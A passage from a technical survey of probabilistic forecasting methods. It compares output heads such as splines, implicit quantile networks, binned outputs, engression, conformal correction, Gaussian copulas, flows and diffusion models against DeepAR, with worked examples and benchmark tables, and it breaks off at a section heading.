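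The last two quantiles determine the upper tail, which is assumed to be exponential. If the 0.9 quantile is 150 and the 0.99 quantile is 200, reducing the probability of exceeding the quantile from 10% to 1% adds 50 units. Each further tenfold reduction adds another 50, so the 0.999 quantile is 250. If the outcomes follow a Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom and variance 1, this rule gives a 0.999 quantile of 4.3 instead of the correct 5.9. For Gaussian outcomes, it gives 3.4 instead of 3.1. The method therefore still assumes a distribution family beyond the last level. A more flexible version, the incremental spline quantile function (ISQF), learns the tail's parameters and adds movable knots between the fixed levels.

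When Park and colleagues attach either head to a direct forecaster, they produce each sample path by drawing one random level and using it for every future step. A path that is high in week one is then equally high, relative to the forecast, in all nine weeks, so the totals behave as if the weeks were perfectly correlated. With DeepAR they draw a new level at each step, which avoids this problem.

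Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, also found movable knots too flexible and fixed 30 pieces in advance, with more near the ends. They wanted forecasts to change less with each update. A shop that orders in March for June may revise the order in April and May, and each revision costs money. In their simulation, two forecasters had almost identical CRPS, but a seller who revised orders as new forecasts arrived earned 0.8 to 3.5% more with the steadier one.

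The training loss combines CRPS with a penalty on revisions. The penalty is the average distance, over all quantile levels, between the quantile function forecast for a date and the forecast for the same date made one period earlier. With a 0.5% worse CRPS, this training reduced revisions by 26% on monthly M4 data and by 60% on daily sales from the M5 competition, added up across stores. A simpler method, averaging each new forecast with the previous one, reduced revisions by 21% on M4 with a 0.7% worse CRPS, and by 50% on M5 with a 0.6% worse CRPS. Training with the penalty is therefore better, but averaging provides much of the same benefit.

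This penalty suits direct forecasters because they produce the quantile function for every future date during training. DeepAR has an explicit distribution only for the next step and would have to estimate the distributions for later steps by sampling.

### Implicit quantile networks

An implicit quantile network takes the quantile level as an extra input. IQN-RNN, the model of Gouttes and colleagues, turns the level $p$ into 64 numbers, $\cos(\pi i p)$ for $i=0,\dots,63$. A small layer converts these into a list as long as the recurrent network's state, which the model uses to rescale the state element by element. Two further layers turn the result into one number, the predicted $p$ quantile.

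At every training step, the program draws a random quantile level and computes the quantile loss at that level. The average of this loss over all levels is half the CRPS, so the network can train on the CRPS without a closed-form expression for it. To forecast, the program draws a random level, takes the network's output as the sample and feeds it back into the network, as DeepAR does with a draw from a Gaussian.

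Nothing prevents the output from falling as the quantile level rises. Gouttes and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating quantiles from 100 sampled values, which amounts to sorting them. *Aurora-X* (2026), a forecasting model with the same kind of head, also has no explicit constraint against such crossing. Its users can request any level directly, so they should check that the quantiles they receive are in order.

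The head accepts a quantile level of 0.999, but it may have learned little about that quantile, because only one level in 1,000 drawn during training is higher and only one outcome in 1,000 exceeds the true quantile. An implicit network also has no readily available density, so the forecaster can't compare it with other models on the log score.

### Turning regression into classification

Another approach divides the range of values into bins and has the network predict a probability for each. As in image classification, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct bin. A binned distribution can have any number of peaks, and one bin can hold all the days with zero sales.

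In *The Effectiveness of Discretization in Forecasting*, Rabanser, Januschowski and colleagues (2020) tested several ways of choosing the bins. With equal widths, many bins cover values that rarely occur, so the researchers mostly used 1,024 bins containing roughly equal numbers of observations. For the output, dividing each series by its average and then using the same bins for all series worked better than giving each series its own bins.

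Each bin returns a single value, so some precision is lost. Suppose the bins cover scaled values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01. Each bin is then one unit wide for a product that averages 100 units a day, and 100 units wide for one that averages 10,000. Draws also cannot exceed the value of the top bin.

The loss also ignores the order of the bins. If sales fall in bin 60, the network gets the same penalty whether it gave the remaining probability to bin 61 or to bin 900. It has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are similar, whereas a Gaussian implies this.

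Rabanser and colleagues compared binned outputs with a Student's t-distribution on nine datasets. Binned outputs clearly helped WaveNet, a convolutional network first designed for audio, and made little difference to a simple feedforward network. They made DeepAR substantially less accurate, for reasons the study did not find, although DeepAR could make good use of binned inputs. DeepAR's output is therefore an exception to the statement in the study's summary that binning almost always improves performance.

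Bergsma, Zeyl and colleagues (2023), in *C2FAR*, reached the opposite conclusion with a network based on DeepAR. Their network locates a value in stages, like reading the digits of a number. For a scaled value of 3.47, it might give a probability of 0.4 to the range from 3 to 4, then 0.3 to the range from 3.4 to 3.5 within it, and then 0.2 to the range from 3.47 to 3.48 within that. The product is 0.024, and dividing it by the final range's width of 0.01 gives a density of 2.4. Three stages of ten bins distinguish 1,000 ranges with 30 outputs, while an ordinary binned head would need 1,000.

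The method draws values uniformly within each bin instead of using a single fixed value. The lowest and highest bins are open-ended and have Pareto tails, whose shape the network predicts. The final bin width also limits the density. With bins of width 0.01, the density cannot exceed 100, so repeated values can't lower the loss indefinitely.

Bergsma and colleagues report that ordinary bins improved accuracy and that binning in several stages improved it further on every dataset. The uniform draws, the Pareto tails and the tuning of the number of bins may explain why bins helped here but harmed DeepAR in the earlier study. Neither study tests the effect of each difference separately.

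### Comparing heads on the same network

Gouttes and colleagues compared several output heads on one recurrent network, keeping the settings the same. The interval score in the table is the width of the 95% interval plus 40 times the distance by which an observed value falls outside it. Lower is better for both scores.

| Head | Electricity, CRPS | Electricity, interval | Traffic, CRPS | Traffic, interval | Wikipedia, CRPS | Wikipedia, interval |
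|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spline (50 pieces) | 0.078 | 8.66 | 0.153 | 8.40 | 0.283 | 23.7 |
| DeepAR, Student's t | 0.062 | 6.79 | 0.172 | 8.03 | 0.235 | 23.8 |
| DeepAR, negative binomial | – | – | – | – | 0.452 | 46.8 |
| Implicit quantile | 0.060 | 8.74 | 0.139 | 7.11 | 0.207 | 19.6 |

A more flexible head did not always improve the forecast. The implicit network had the best CRPS on all three datasets, but on electricity it beat Student's t by only 3%, and its intervals were clearly worse. The spline scored worse than Student's t on two of the three datasets.

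The negative binomial's poor result is surprising, because daily visits to Wikipedia pages are counts. When counts are large, it matters little that they are whole numbers, so the gap probably comes from scaling or training. All the models used recommended settings without further tuning and trained for only ten epochs. The spline and the implicit network also had the advantage of training on CRPS or an estimate of it, while DeepAR trained on likelihood.

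The same paper tested the two flexible heads on simulated data with three separate peaks. The implicit network scored 0.776 on CRPS and the spline 0.780. These scores are weak evidence about whether either head learned the shape, because a single-peaked Gaussian with the correct mean and variance would have an expected CRPS just 3% worse than the true distribution's.

That comparison has no Gaussian head, but Park and colleagues include one in an appendix, where they attach four heads to DeepAR itself and average the results over four runs. The quantile loss in this table is averaged over five quantile levels from 0.01 to 0.99. The interval score is for 98% intervals and weights misses by a factor of 100.

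| Head | Electricity, quantile loss | Electricity, interval | Traffic, quantile loss | Traffic, interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.053 | 10.3 | 0.126 | 10.9 |
| Spline | 0.054 | 12.5 | 0.111 | 12.0 |
| Incremental | 0.048 | 15.9 | 0.119 | 12.6 |
| Incremental spline | 0.055 | 14.4 | 0.111 | 12.6 |

On the traffic dataset, both spline heads reduced the average loss by 12%. On the electricity dataset, the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The Gaussian had the best 98% intervals on both datasets, although road occupancy cannot be exactly Gaussian. For a decision that depends on the extremes, these results give no reason to replace the Gaussian with a spline.

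Newer evidence also shows small differences between flexible heads. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) trained new heads on the internal states of pretrained forecasting models, and the quantile, Student's t and mixture heads had very similar calibration errors on all datasets. *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) argues that for financial returns the head matters more than the rest of the network. However, one of its three heads is a point forecast with a constant standard deviation added afterwards. Part of any advantage over that head may come from letting the spread change over time, which an ordinary Gaussian head also does.

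### The cost in data, tails and speed

A flexible head estimates each part of the distribution from the few observations that fall there. A Gaussian head uses all the observations to estimate a mean and standard deviation, then derives every quantile from them. For Gaussian outcomes whose distribution never changes, the table shows how many times as much data it takes to estimate a quantile with the same precision without assuming a Gaussian shape.

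| Quantile | Data needed, relative to a Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 1.6 times |
| 0.99 | 3.8 times |
| 0.999 | 15 times |

For the product with gamma demand, the Gaussian's 0.99 quantile stays 35 units too low however long the history is. An estimate that doesn't assume a particular distribution has a standard error of about $338/\sqrt n$ after $n$ observations, so it takes roughly 100 observations for the error to fall to 35. With fewer, the Gaussian may well give the better stock level despite its bias.

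The heads also differ in how much they compute and in what happens beyond the last quantile.

| Head | Outputs per step | Beyond the last quantile or bin |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2 | Gaussian tail |
| Nine quantiles | 9 | nothing beyond the 0.9 quantile |
| Spline, 50 pieces | 101 | a fixed largest value |
| Incremental, five levels | 5 | exponential tail |
| Implicit quantile | 1 for each requested level | whatever the network has learned near level 1 |
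| Ordinary bins | 1,024 | the value of the top bin |
| C2FAR, three stages of ten bins | 30, plus tail shapes | Pareto tail |

Speed depends less on the number of outputs than on the number of calculations that must run in order. Gouttes and colleagues found that the models in their comparison needed similar training time and memory. C2FAR is slower to sample from, because each stage needs the result of the one before, and its forecasting version has a separate recurrent network for every stage. A 52-week path with three stages takes 156 sequential draws instead of 52. A direct forecaster that outputs a list of quantiles needs only one pass for all 52 weeks, so it is the fastest choice for a shop that doesn't need paths.

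### Engression

Engression turns almost any forecasting network into a probabilistic one by adding random noise to its inputs. Each draw of noise produces a different forecast, and the network learns to transform the noise so that the spread of the forecasts matches the uncertainty. The user chooses the noise but doesn't have to specify an output distribution.

In *EngressionTS*, Tomar and colleagues train the network with two noisy copies of each input. For a single value, the loss is the average distance of the two forecasts from the outcome, minus half the distance between the forecasts. If the outcome is 120 and both forecasts are 125, the loss is 5. If the forecasts are 100 and 150, the loss is $25-25=0$. Without the second term, the network would do best by ignoring the noise and always forecasting the median. Averaged over many draws, the loss equals the CRPS. For several values at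 once, the same formula with distances between vectors is called the energy score.

They compared engression with Gaussian outputs, nine quantiles and two conformal methods on eleven networks and three datasets. Engression had the lowest CRPS in 20 of the 33 comparisons and the Gaussian in 6. But engression's 95% intervals were often far too narrow. On electricity data, their median coverage across the eleven networks was 63%, compared with 92% for the Gaussian.

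A forecast can have a good CRPS and still produce such poor intervals. A Gaussian forecast with less than half the correct standard deviation would also cover 63% of Gaussian outcomes, yet its expected CRPS would be only 10% above the best possible. A planner who needs a high quantile should therefore not choose engression based on its CRPS alone.

The results also depend heavily on the network. On traffic data, an LSTM that forecasts step by step scored 0.571 with a Gaussian output and 0.186 with engression. An LSTM that outputs all steps at once scored 0.086 with the Gaussian and 0.101 with engression. The large gap for the step-by-step network suggests that it trained badly with the Gaussian loss, since the Gaussian output did very well on the other network. All networks used default settings. The repeated runs varied only the sampling, so they don't show how much the results would change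 with retraining.

### Conformal correction

Conformal prediction adjusts a trained network's intervals to fit recent errors, without retraining the network. The forecaster holds out a calibration period from training and gives each forecast in that period an error score. With 99 scores and a target coverage of 90%, the forecaster takes the 90th smallest score and makes future intervals just wide enough to include errors of that size.

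If the next error comes from the same process as the 99 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the earlier scores, whatever the shape of the distribution and however inaccurate the network is.

Tomar and colleagues use two versions. One scores each forecast by its absolute error and adds the same margin on both sides of every future forecast. The other, conformalized quantile regression, adjusts the interval between two predicted quantiles, whose width can vary from forecast to forecast. Suppose the quantiles are 80 and 130. An outcome of 140 scores 10 because it is 10 above the interval, while an outcome of 100 scores $-20$ because it is 20 inside the nearer limit. If the selected score is 6, the corrected interval runs from 74 to 136.

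For a Gaussian DeepAR, a natural score is the absolute standardised error. The corrected interval is $\mu\pm c\sigma$, with a separate factor $c$ for each coverage level. In the earlier example, where outcomes follow a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, $c$ would approach 0.44 for the 50% interval and 1.84 for the 95% interval, compared with 0.67 and 1.96 for a Gaussian.

The guarantee requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Time series often violate this. If the calibration period is calm and the forecast period is turbulent, the intervals will be too narrow. A season, a trend or a new competitor can have the same effect. Using only recent errors helps, but leaves fewer errors for calibration.

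Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average. The intervals may cover 94% of outcomes overall but only 70% on Saturdays, if they cover 98% on other days. Calibrating separately on Saturdays would correct this, but with only a seventh of the data. Extreme levels also need longer calibration periods, since a finite 95% interval requires at least 19 scores and a 99.9% interval at least 999.

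On the electricity data in *EngressionTS*, the two conformal methods had median coverages of 79%, against a stated target of 95%. The quantile networks predicted no level outside 0.1 to 0.9, so their widest interval was an 80% interval. The conformal intervals were probably 80% intervals too, and if so, the correction worked almost as intended. This also weakens the paper's criticism that Gaussian intervals are too wide, because a Gaussian's 95% interval is 1.5 times as wide as its 80% interval.

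DeepAR needs a full distribution to draw its next input from, and a corrected interval doesn't provide one. A related method keeps the sampling but draws from past errors. At each step, the program picks a standardised error from the calibration period at random, multiplies it by the predicted standard deviation and adds the predicted mean. The Gaussian is then used only to train the mean and standard deviation, and the shape comes from past errors. No draw can be more standard deviations from the predicted mean than the largest error in the calibration period. Van Belle and colleagues include a simple version among their baselines. For exponential smoothing, replacing Gaussian errors with resampled ones improved CRPS by 1.2% on M4 and made no difference on M5.

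Correcting the interval for each week does not correct the interval for a nine-week total. The forecaster can calibrate the totals directly, but collecting 99 separate nine-week periods takes 17 years. Pooling many products shortens the wait only if their errors don't all come from a shared cause, such as a heatwave.

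## Modelling errors that are correlated over time and across series

Even a perfect output head describes only the next value of one series. The distribution of a total over several days or products also depends on how the errors are correlated. DeepAR assumes the errors are independent across series and, given the network's state, over time.

### What independence costs

Suppose the forecast errors of ten products all have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the total contains ten variances and 90 covariances:

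$$10\sigma^2+90\times0.3\,\sigma^2=37\sigma^2.$$

The variance of the total would be $10\sigma^2$ if the errors were independent. The true variance is 3.7 times as large, so an interval for the total that assumes independence is about half as wide as it should be. A nominal 95% interval contains the total only 69% of the time. For $n$ series with correlation $\rho$, the ratio of the true variance to the variance under independence is $1+(n-1)\rho$, so the error grows as the planner adds up more products.

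When errors are negatively correlated, assuming independence makes the interval for a total too wide. This can happen when customers who buy a red umbrella don't buy a blue one, so unexpectedly high sales of one tend to come with unexpectedly low sales of the other. With a correlation of $-0.1$ between every pair of ten products, the interval for the total is about three times as wide as it should be. For a difference, positive correlation also makes the interval too wide. A planner who moves stock between two shops needs the difference in their sales, and with a correlation of 0.3, assuming independence makes that interval 20% too wide.

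Ignoring correlation over time usually does less damage than ignoring it across series, because DeepAR's paths carry some of the dependence over time, as the shuffling test showed. They still lack any correlation that remains in the errors. Suppose that correlation is 0.3 from one day to the next, 0.09 over two days and so on, and the predicted means don't react to earlier errors. The standard deviation of a weekly total is then 30% larger than if the errors were independent.

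### Errors that persist from one step to the next

In principle the network could remove this correlation. It receives yesterday's sales, and its state can hold yesterday's forecast, so it could compute yesterday's error and adjust today's forecast. But in *Better Batch for Deep Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Zheng, Choi and Sun (2023) found clear correlation between DeepAR's errors in neighbouring hours on M4 data. They attribute such correlation to missing covariates and inadequate models. If a local festival raises sales for a week, for example, the network would have to detect it from the first day of high sales. Such a day is usually just noise, though, so a network with limited data may learn a compromise and react too little during festivals.

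Their remedy changes the training windows and the loss. The program groups $D$ consecutive windows, each of which predicts one step, and treats the $D$ standardised errors as one draw from a joint Gaussian with correlation matrix $C_t$. A small extra layer reads the network's state and mixes this matrix from fixed patterns:

$$C_t=\sum_m w_{m,t}K_m,\qquad K_m^{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{l_m^2}\right).$$

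The lengths $l_m$ are 1, 2 and 3 steps, and a further pattern has no correlation. The weights $w_{m,t}$ sum to 1 and change over time. If the pattern with length 2 and the uncorrelated pattern each have a weight of one half, errors one step apart have a correlation of 0.39 and errors two steps apart have a correlation of 0.18.

When forecasting, the program uses the recent errors to shift and narrow the next distribution. With a single past error $\varepsilon$ and correlation $c$, the corrected mean and standard deviation are

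$$\bar\mu=\mu+\sigma c\,\varepsilon,\qquad \bar\sigma=\sigma\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

If yesterday's sales were 1.5 standard deviations above the forecast and today's forecast is 110 with a standard deviation of 20, a correlation of 0.39 between the two days' errors raises today's forecast to 122 and reduces its standard deviation to 18.4. For later steps, the program treats each sampled error as if it had been observed, so a path that starts with a large error tends to continue with errors in the same direction.

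This correction lowered DeepAR's CRPS on all nine datasets that Zheng and colleagues tested, by 8.8% on average. The reductions ranged from 0.8% on daily Uber pickups to 18% on quarterly economic data. Two of the 18 quantile losses got worse, by 0.8% and 6.1%. Training took between about half and nearly eight times as long in total as it did for ordinary DeepAR.

The baseline was rather weak, however, because its context was only as long as the forecast horizon (one hour for the five-minute traffic data) and the only past value the network received at each step was the previous one. A DeepAR with a longer context and lagged inputs might leave less correlation to correct. The scores are also computed separately for each future step, so they don't measure whether intervals for totals improved. The patterns allow only positive correlation, so they cannot describe customers who stock up today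 and buy less tomorrow.

### A Gaussian copula across series

Correlated errors across series are hard to model mainly because there are so many pairs of series. A covariance matrix for 1,000 series has about 500,000 distinct entries, and evaluating a Gaussian likelihood with it takes on the order of a billion operations. *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes* (Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider et al., 2019) addresses both this problem and the assumption that each series has Gaussian outputs.

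A copula describes how variables depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each one. The method works as follows.

1. For each series, the program estimates a distribution function $\hat F_i$ from the last 100 observations.
2. It replaces each value by $x_{i,t}=\Phi^{-1}(\hat F_i(z_{i,t}))$, the point at the same quantile level of a standard normal. For the product with gamma demand, the median of 92 units becomes 0 and the 0.9 quantile of 167 becomes 1.28.
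3. An LSTM with shared weights reads each series separately. For each one it outputs a mean, a variance $d_i$ and a list $v_i$ of ten numbers.
4. The transformed values of all series together follow a Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma = D+VV^\top$, where $D$ holds the variances $d_i$ on its diagonal and the rows of $V$ are the lists $v_i$.
5. To forecast, the program draws from this Gaussian, converts each value back with $\Phi$ and the inverse of $\hat F_i$, and feeds the results into the next step.

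The matrix $VV^\top$ has low rank because ten shared influences produce all the correlation between series. One influence might act like the weather and another like school holidays, and $v_i$ measures how strongly series $i$ responds to each. A single influence with a coefficient of $\sqrt{0.3}$ for every series, plus independent noise of variance 0.7, reproduces the ten products above. The covariance matrix for 1,000 series can now be specified with 11,000 numbers. Any subset of jointly Gaussian variables is also jointly Gaussian, so the program can train on 20 randomly chosen series at a time.

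The copula only partly removes the assumption that each series is Gaussian. Step 2 makes the pooled histogram of a series bell-shaped, but the model requires each value to be Gaussian given the past. For the shop that sells about 100 units on weekdays and 200 on Saturdays, with a standard deviation of 20 on either kind of day, weekday sales of 60, 100 and 140 are evenly spaced, but the transformation turns them into about $-2$, $-0.2$ and $1$, so a weekday forecast that was exactly Gaussian becomes skewed.

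The method also assumes that the distribution of each series stays the same over time. Salinas and colleagues suggest removing any trend first. To keep the estimated distribution stable, they limit $\hat F_i$ to between about 2% and 98%, so every value in the top 2% enters the network as the same number, 2.04. Unless the program extrapolates, no sampled value can exceed the largest of the last 100 observations. The copula is therefore poorly suited to setting a stock level that demand should exceed only once in a thousand days.

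### Joint extremes

The dependence between series remains Gaussian, which matters most when several series are extreme at once. Suppose demand at two power substations has a correlation of 0.5, and demand at one exceeds a high quantile. The table shows the probability that demand at the other exceeds the same quantile. The second column uses a Student's t copula with the same correlation parameter and 4 degrees of freedom, under which extreme days at the two substations are more likely to coincide.

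| Quantile | Gaussian copula | Student's t copula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 24% | 34% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 29% |
| 0.999 | 5% | 26% |

The probability that one substation exceeds a high quantile of its load when the other does approaches zero under the Gaussian copula as the quantile rises, for any correlation below 1, but levels off at about 25% under the Student's t copula. If each substation can carry loads up to its own 0.999 quantile, the two would be overloaded together about five times as often under the Student's t copula. Better distributions for the individual substations would not change this. A covariance matrix that changes over time helps where extremes occur at predictable times, such as rush hours, because the network can raise the correlation for those hours.

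Resampling past errors, as in the previous section, can also reproduce these correlations without changing a trained DeepAR model. Each draw must pick one random day and use its errors for all series, rather than sampling each series' error separately. If 50 drinks all sold far above forecast on one hot day, that pattern can then recur in the sample paths. Drawing whole weeks instead of days also preserves correlation over time. However, this method cannot produce joint patterns that did not occur in the calibration period.

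### Scoring the sum

Most research on forecasting many series together reports CRPS-sum, the score for their total, which FinStressTS also uses. Salinas and colleagues used it to compare three networks that rescale their data. The first reads all series at once and gives them independent errors. The other two use the low-rank Gaussian, one with the copula's transformation and one without.

| Dataset | Number of series | Independent errors | Low-rank Gaussian | Low-rank Gaussian with copula |
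|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 8 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Solar power | 137 | 0.391 | 0.368 | 0.337 |
| Electricity | 370 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| Road traffic | 963 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.078 |
| Taxi rides | 1,214 | 0.506 | 0.183 | 0.208 |
| Wikipedia | 2,000 | 0.133 | 1.483 | 0.086 |

The average score with independent errors is 40% higher than with the copula, but the taxi and Wikipedia datasets account for most of the difference. Without the copula's transformation, the low-rank Gaussian failed completely on the Wikipedia data, but the transformation made little difference on electricity and traffic. A second implementation of the copula model scored 0.050 on traffic and 0.404 on solar power, so implementation details can matter as much as the choice between these methods.

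CRPS-sum is also less sensitive to dependence than its role suggests. For the ten products above, a forecast that assumes independence gives the total only 0.52 times the correct standard deviation, yet by the formula given for FinStressTS, its expected score is only 7% worse than the best possible. With 1,000 products it would be 36% worse, and the limit is 41%, for a forecast with no spread. The gap of 143% on taxi rides must therefore come largely from something other than ignored correlation, such as better means. Checking the coverage of intervals for the total would reveal ignored correlation much more clearly.

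CRPS-sum also can't be used to tell which series depend on which, because it depends only on the forecast of their total. Two groups of five products, with a correlation of 0.675 within each group and none between them, have the same total variance of $37\sigma^2$ as ten products with a correlation of 0.3 throughout. But a warehouse that stocks just one group would need an interval 30% wider in the first case. Swapping the forecasts of two products would also leave CRPS-sum unchanged.

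Salinas and colleagues left DeepAR out of the comparison on sums because it cannot produce correlated samples across series. In their comparison of single-series forecasts, DeepAR had a slightly better CRPS on exchange rates and taxi rides, and the copula model on solar power and electricity. One would expect such a mixed result, since modelling the dependence between series affects forecasts of sums more than forecasts of each series.

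### Correlation in both directions

A heatwave raises the sales of many drinks today and will probably do so again tomorrow. *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors* (Zheng and Sun, 2024) combines the two ideas above to model this. The low-rank Gaussian draws its shared influences afresh at every step, but Zheng and Sun let them persist, using the same mixture of correlation patterns over time. Each series' own noise stays independent, so the method can model the effect of a heatwave but not a run of high sales for a single drink.

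The method improved CRPS-sum by an average of 13.8% over nine datasets when added to GPVar, the low-rank model from the copula paper. The score improved by 57% on Wikipedia and 41% on traffic but worsened by 72% on exchange rates, where a simple linear model of all the currencies beat every neural network. When added to a transformer, the method improved the score by an average of 6.9% but worsened it on electricity and traffic.

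Zheng and Sun also trained the original models with a multivariate Student's t. This helped on some datasets, but a Gaussian corrected for correlated errors did as well on those. They suggest that a wrong output shape can itself leave correlated errors, which makes the assumptions of Gaussian outputs and uncorrelated errors harder to separate in practice than in theory. In the example they examined, the uncorrelated pattern had the largest weight throughout, so the remaining correlation was mild, and it peaked around 17:00 each day.

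### Normalising flows

A normalising flow can model several series jointly without assuming that their distributions or the dependence between them are Gaussian. It is an invertible function that turns the values of all series into independent standard normal variables. *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting via Conditioned Normalizing Flows* (Rasul, Sheikh and colleagues, 2020) uses the state of a recurrent network or a transformer to control this function at each time step.

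One building block, the coupling layer, leaves some series unchanged and rescales the others by amounts that depend on the unchanged ones. For two series,

$$y_1=x_1,\qquad y_2=x_2\,e^{s(x_1)}+t(x_1),$$

where neural networks compute $s$ and $t$. The log-density is that of two independent normals at $y_1$ and $y_2$, plus $s(x_1)$ for the stretching. The program can therefore train on the exact likelihood, as DeepAR does. To sample, it draws $y_1$ and $y_2$ and runs the layer backwards.

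Suppose $t$ is zero, and $s$ is $-\log 3$ when $x_1$ exceeds 2 and zero otherwise. The second series then has three times its usual spread on days when the first exceeds 2, so its probability of exceeding 2 is 25% on those days and 2.3% on all others. The correlation between the two series is zero, so a Gaussian copula would treat them as independent.

In practice, a flow stacks several coupling layers and varies which series stay fixed. A masked autoregressive flow instead lets each series depend on all the earlier ones in a chosen order. This is more flexible, but the series must be sampled one at a time, so a 24-hour forecast for 963 roads takes 23,112 consecutive steps per layer, compared with 24 for a coupling layer. For counts, Rasul and colleagues add random noise between 0 and 1, because the flow could otherwise assign unlimited density to whole numbers. The flow also models a fixed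 set of series, so a shop that adds a product has to change and retrain the model, whereas DeepAR can forecast the new product straight away.

### Diffusion and flow matching

*TimeGrad*, the model that Rasul, Seward and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Autoregressive Denoising Diffusion Models for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, learns to remove noise instead. During training the program takes the true values $x^0$ of all series at one time step, picks a noise level $n$ from 1 to 100 and mixes in standard normal noise $\epsilon$:

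$$x^n=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x^0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,\epsilon.$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_n$ falls from nearly 1 at the first noise level to about 0.006 at the last, where the values are almost entirely noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy values, the noise level and the state of an LSTM as inputs, and is trained to predict the noise by minimising the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2$. For example, with a scaled value of 1.2, noise of $-0.5$ and $\bar\alpha_n=0.5$, the noisy input is 0.49 and the target output is $-0.5$.

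The program samples each time step by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it 100 times, adding a small amount of fresh noise after every pass but the last. It then feeds the result into the LSTM and repeats the process for the next time step. A 52-week path therefore takes 5,200 consecutive passes through the denoising network, whereas DeepAR draws 52 values. The squared-error loss comes from a bound on the likelihood, so the model has no exact density from which to compute a log score.

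Flow matching replaces the noisy route with a straight one. The program draws noise $x_0$, pairs it with a real observation $x_1$ and picks a random point on the line between them, $x_s=(1-s)x_0+s\,x_1$. The network, again trained with squared error, learns to predict the direction $x_1-x_0$ from $x_s$, $s$ and the history. For noise of $-0.5$ and an observation of 1.2, the halfway point is 0.35 and the direction is 1.7. The lines for many pairs pass near the same point, so the network learns their average direction there. To forecast, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps. The user can choose fewer steps to get a sample faster, but the sample will be rougher.

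TSFlow, the model that did best on rare jumps in FinStressTS, starts from noise drawn from a Gaussian process. This noise is already correlated over time, so the network has less structure to create.

Flexible distributions have not reliably improved forecasts. Wang and colleagues, who defended the Gaussian loss above, compared such models on nine datasets with horizons of up to 720 steps. PatchTST, to which they added a Gaussian head, had a lower CRPS than TimeGrad on seven datasets and than a coupling-layer flow on five. NsDiff, a newer diffusion model, beat PatchTST on six. Long horizons put step-by-step models at a disadvantage. CRPS is also calculated on single values, so the comparison does not measure how well the models capture dependence between series, which flows and TimeGrad were designed to do.

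### Faster generative forecasters

*Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (Kan, Park and colleagues, 2022) presents one of two methods that produce a whole path in one pass. It extends the quantile function to several future steps. To forecast nine weeks of sales, the program draws nine random levels, and a network converts them jointly into nine sales figures. The network is the gradient of a convex function, which generalises the rule that a higher level must not give a lower quantile.

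A Gaussian case shows how this creates dependence. The method can also start from independent standard normal numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$. For two weeks with a correlation of 0.6, the function is

$$z_1=0.95u_1+0.32u_2,\qquad z_2=0.32u_1+0.95u_2.$$

Each number influences both weeks, so no level corresponds to just one week. The network can learn curved versions of the same mapping. It trains on the likelihood, as a flow does, or on the energy score, as engression does. Kan and colleagues report that their model forecasts single weeks about as accurately as leading methods. Unlike MQ-RNN, it also provides the distribution of the nine-week total.

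The other method combines a Gaussian with a flexible mapping. In Li, Tan and colleagues' *Parametric Prior Mapping Framework for Non-stationary Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a small network takes the history as input and outputs the means and standard deviations of hidden Gaussian variables. The method draws 100 samples of these variables, and a second network turns each sample into a forecast for the full horizon. To get a density from the forecasts, the method places a narrow Gaussian on each one and averages the curves. The loss combines the resulting negative log-likelihood with the squared error of the average forecast.

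The table shows results for horizons of 192 steps. The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the bars of a PIT histogram and their correct height.

| Model | Electricity, CRPS | Electricity, calibration error | Traffic, CRPS | Traffic, calibration error | Weather, CRPS | Weather, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.376 | 3.8 | 0.496 | 5.5 | 0.293 | 7.2 |
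| TimeGrad | 0.405 | 5.8 | 0.694 | 6.5 | 0.362 | 3.0 |
| NsDiff | 0.286 | 7.6 | 0.367 | 8.4 | 0.253 | 5.1 |
| Parametric Prior Mapping | 0.206 | 2.4 | 0.252 | 2.7 | 0.215 | 2.7 |

Parametric Prior Mapping had the lowest CRPS on all seven datasets in the study and the best calibration on four. It forecast 2 to 100 times faster than leading diffusion models. DeepAR, with default settings, had a lower CRPS than TimeGrad on all seven datasets and better calibration on five. NsDiff had a lower CRPS than DeepAR on all seven, but its calibration was clearly worse on the electricity and traffic datasets.

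The new method keeps most of its advantage without its flexible shape. Li and colleagues tested this by using the Gaussian as the forecast, without the second network. On traffic this scored 0.266, far ahead of every competing model. Adding the flexible mapping improved the score by only 5% and made calibration slightly worse. On one of the transformer datasets, the mapping left the CRPS unchanged but reduced the calibration error from 2.3 to 1.6.

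The method also does not solve the problem of correlated errors. Its loss scores each series and each future step separately, so training does not reward paths for having the right correlations across steps or series. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose the energy score as a possible remedy. Until someone tests that, a planner who wants to use the paths to forecast a weekly total or the total for a shared warehouse should check the coverage of those totals on held-out data.

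## Choosing between DeepAR and newer forecasting models

In public benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, the best pretrained models forecast clearly better than DeepAR on average. But the gap varies widely between kinds of data, and in an earlier benchmark it almost disappeared on sales data. The benchmarks also rarely score forecasts of totals over several steps or of extreme quantiles, which many inventory and risk decisions depend on.

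### DeepAR in the public benchmarks

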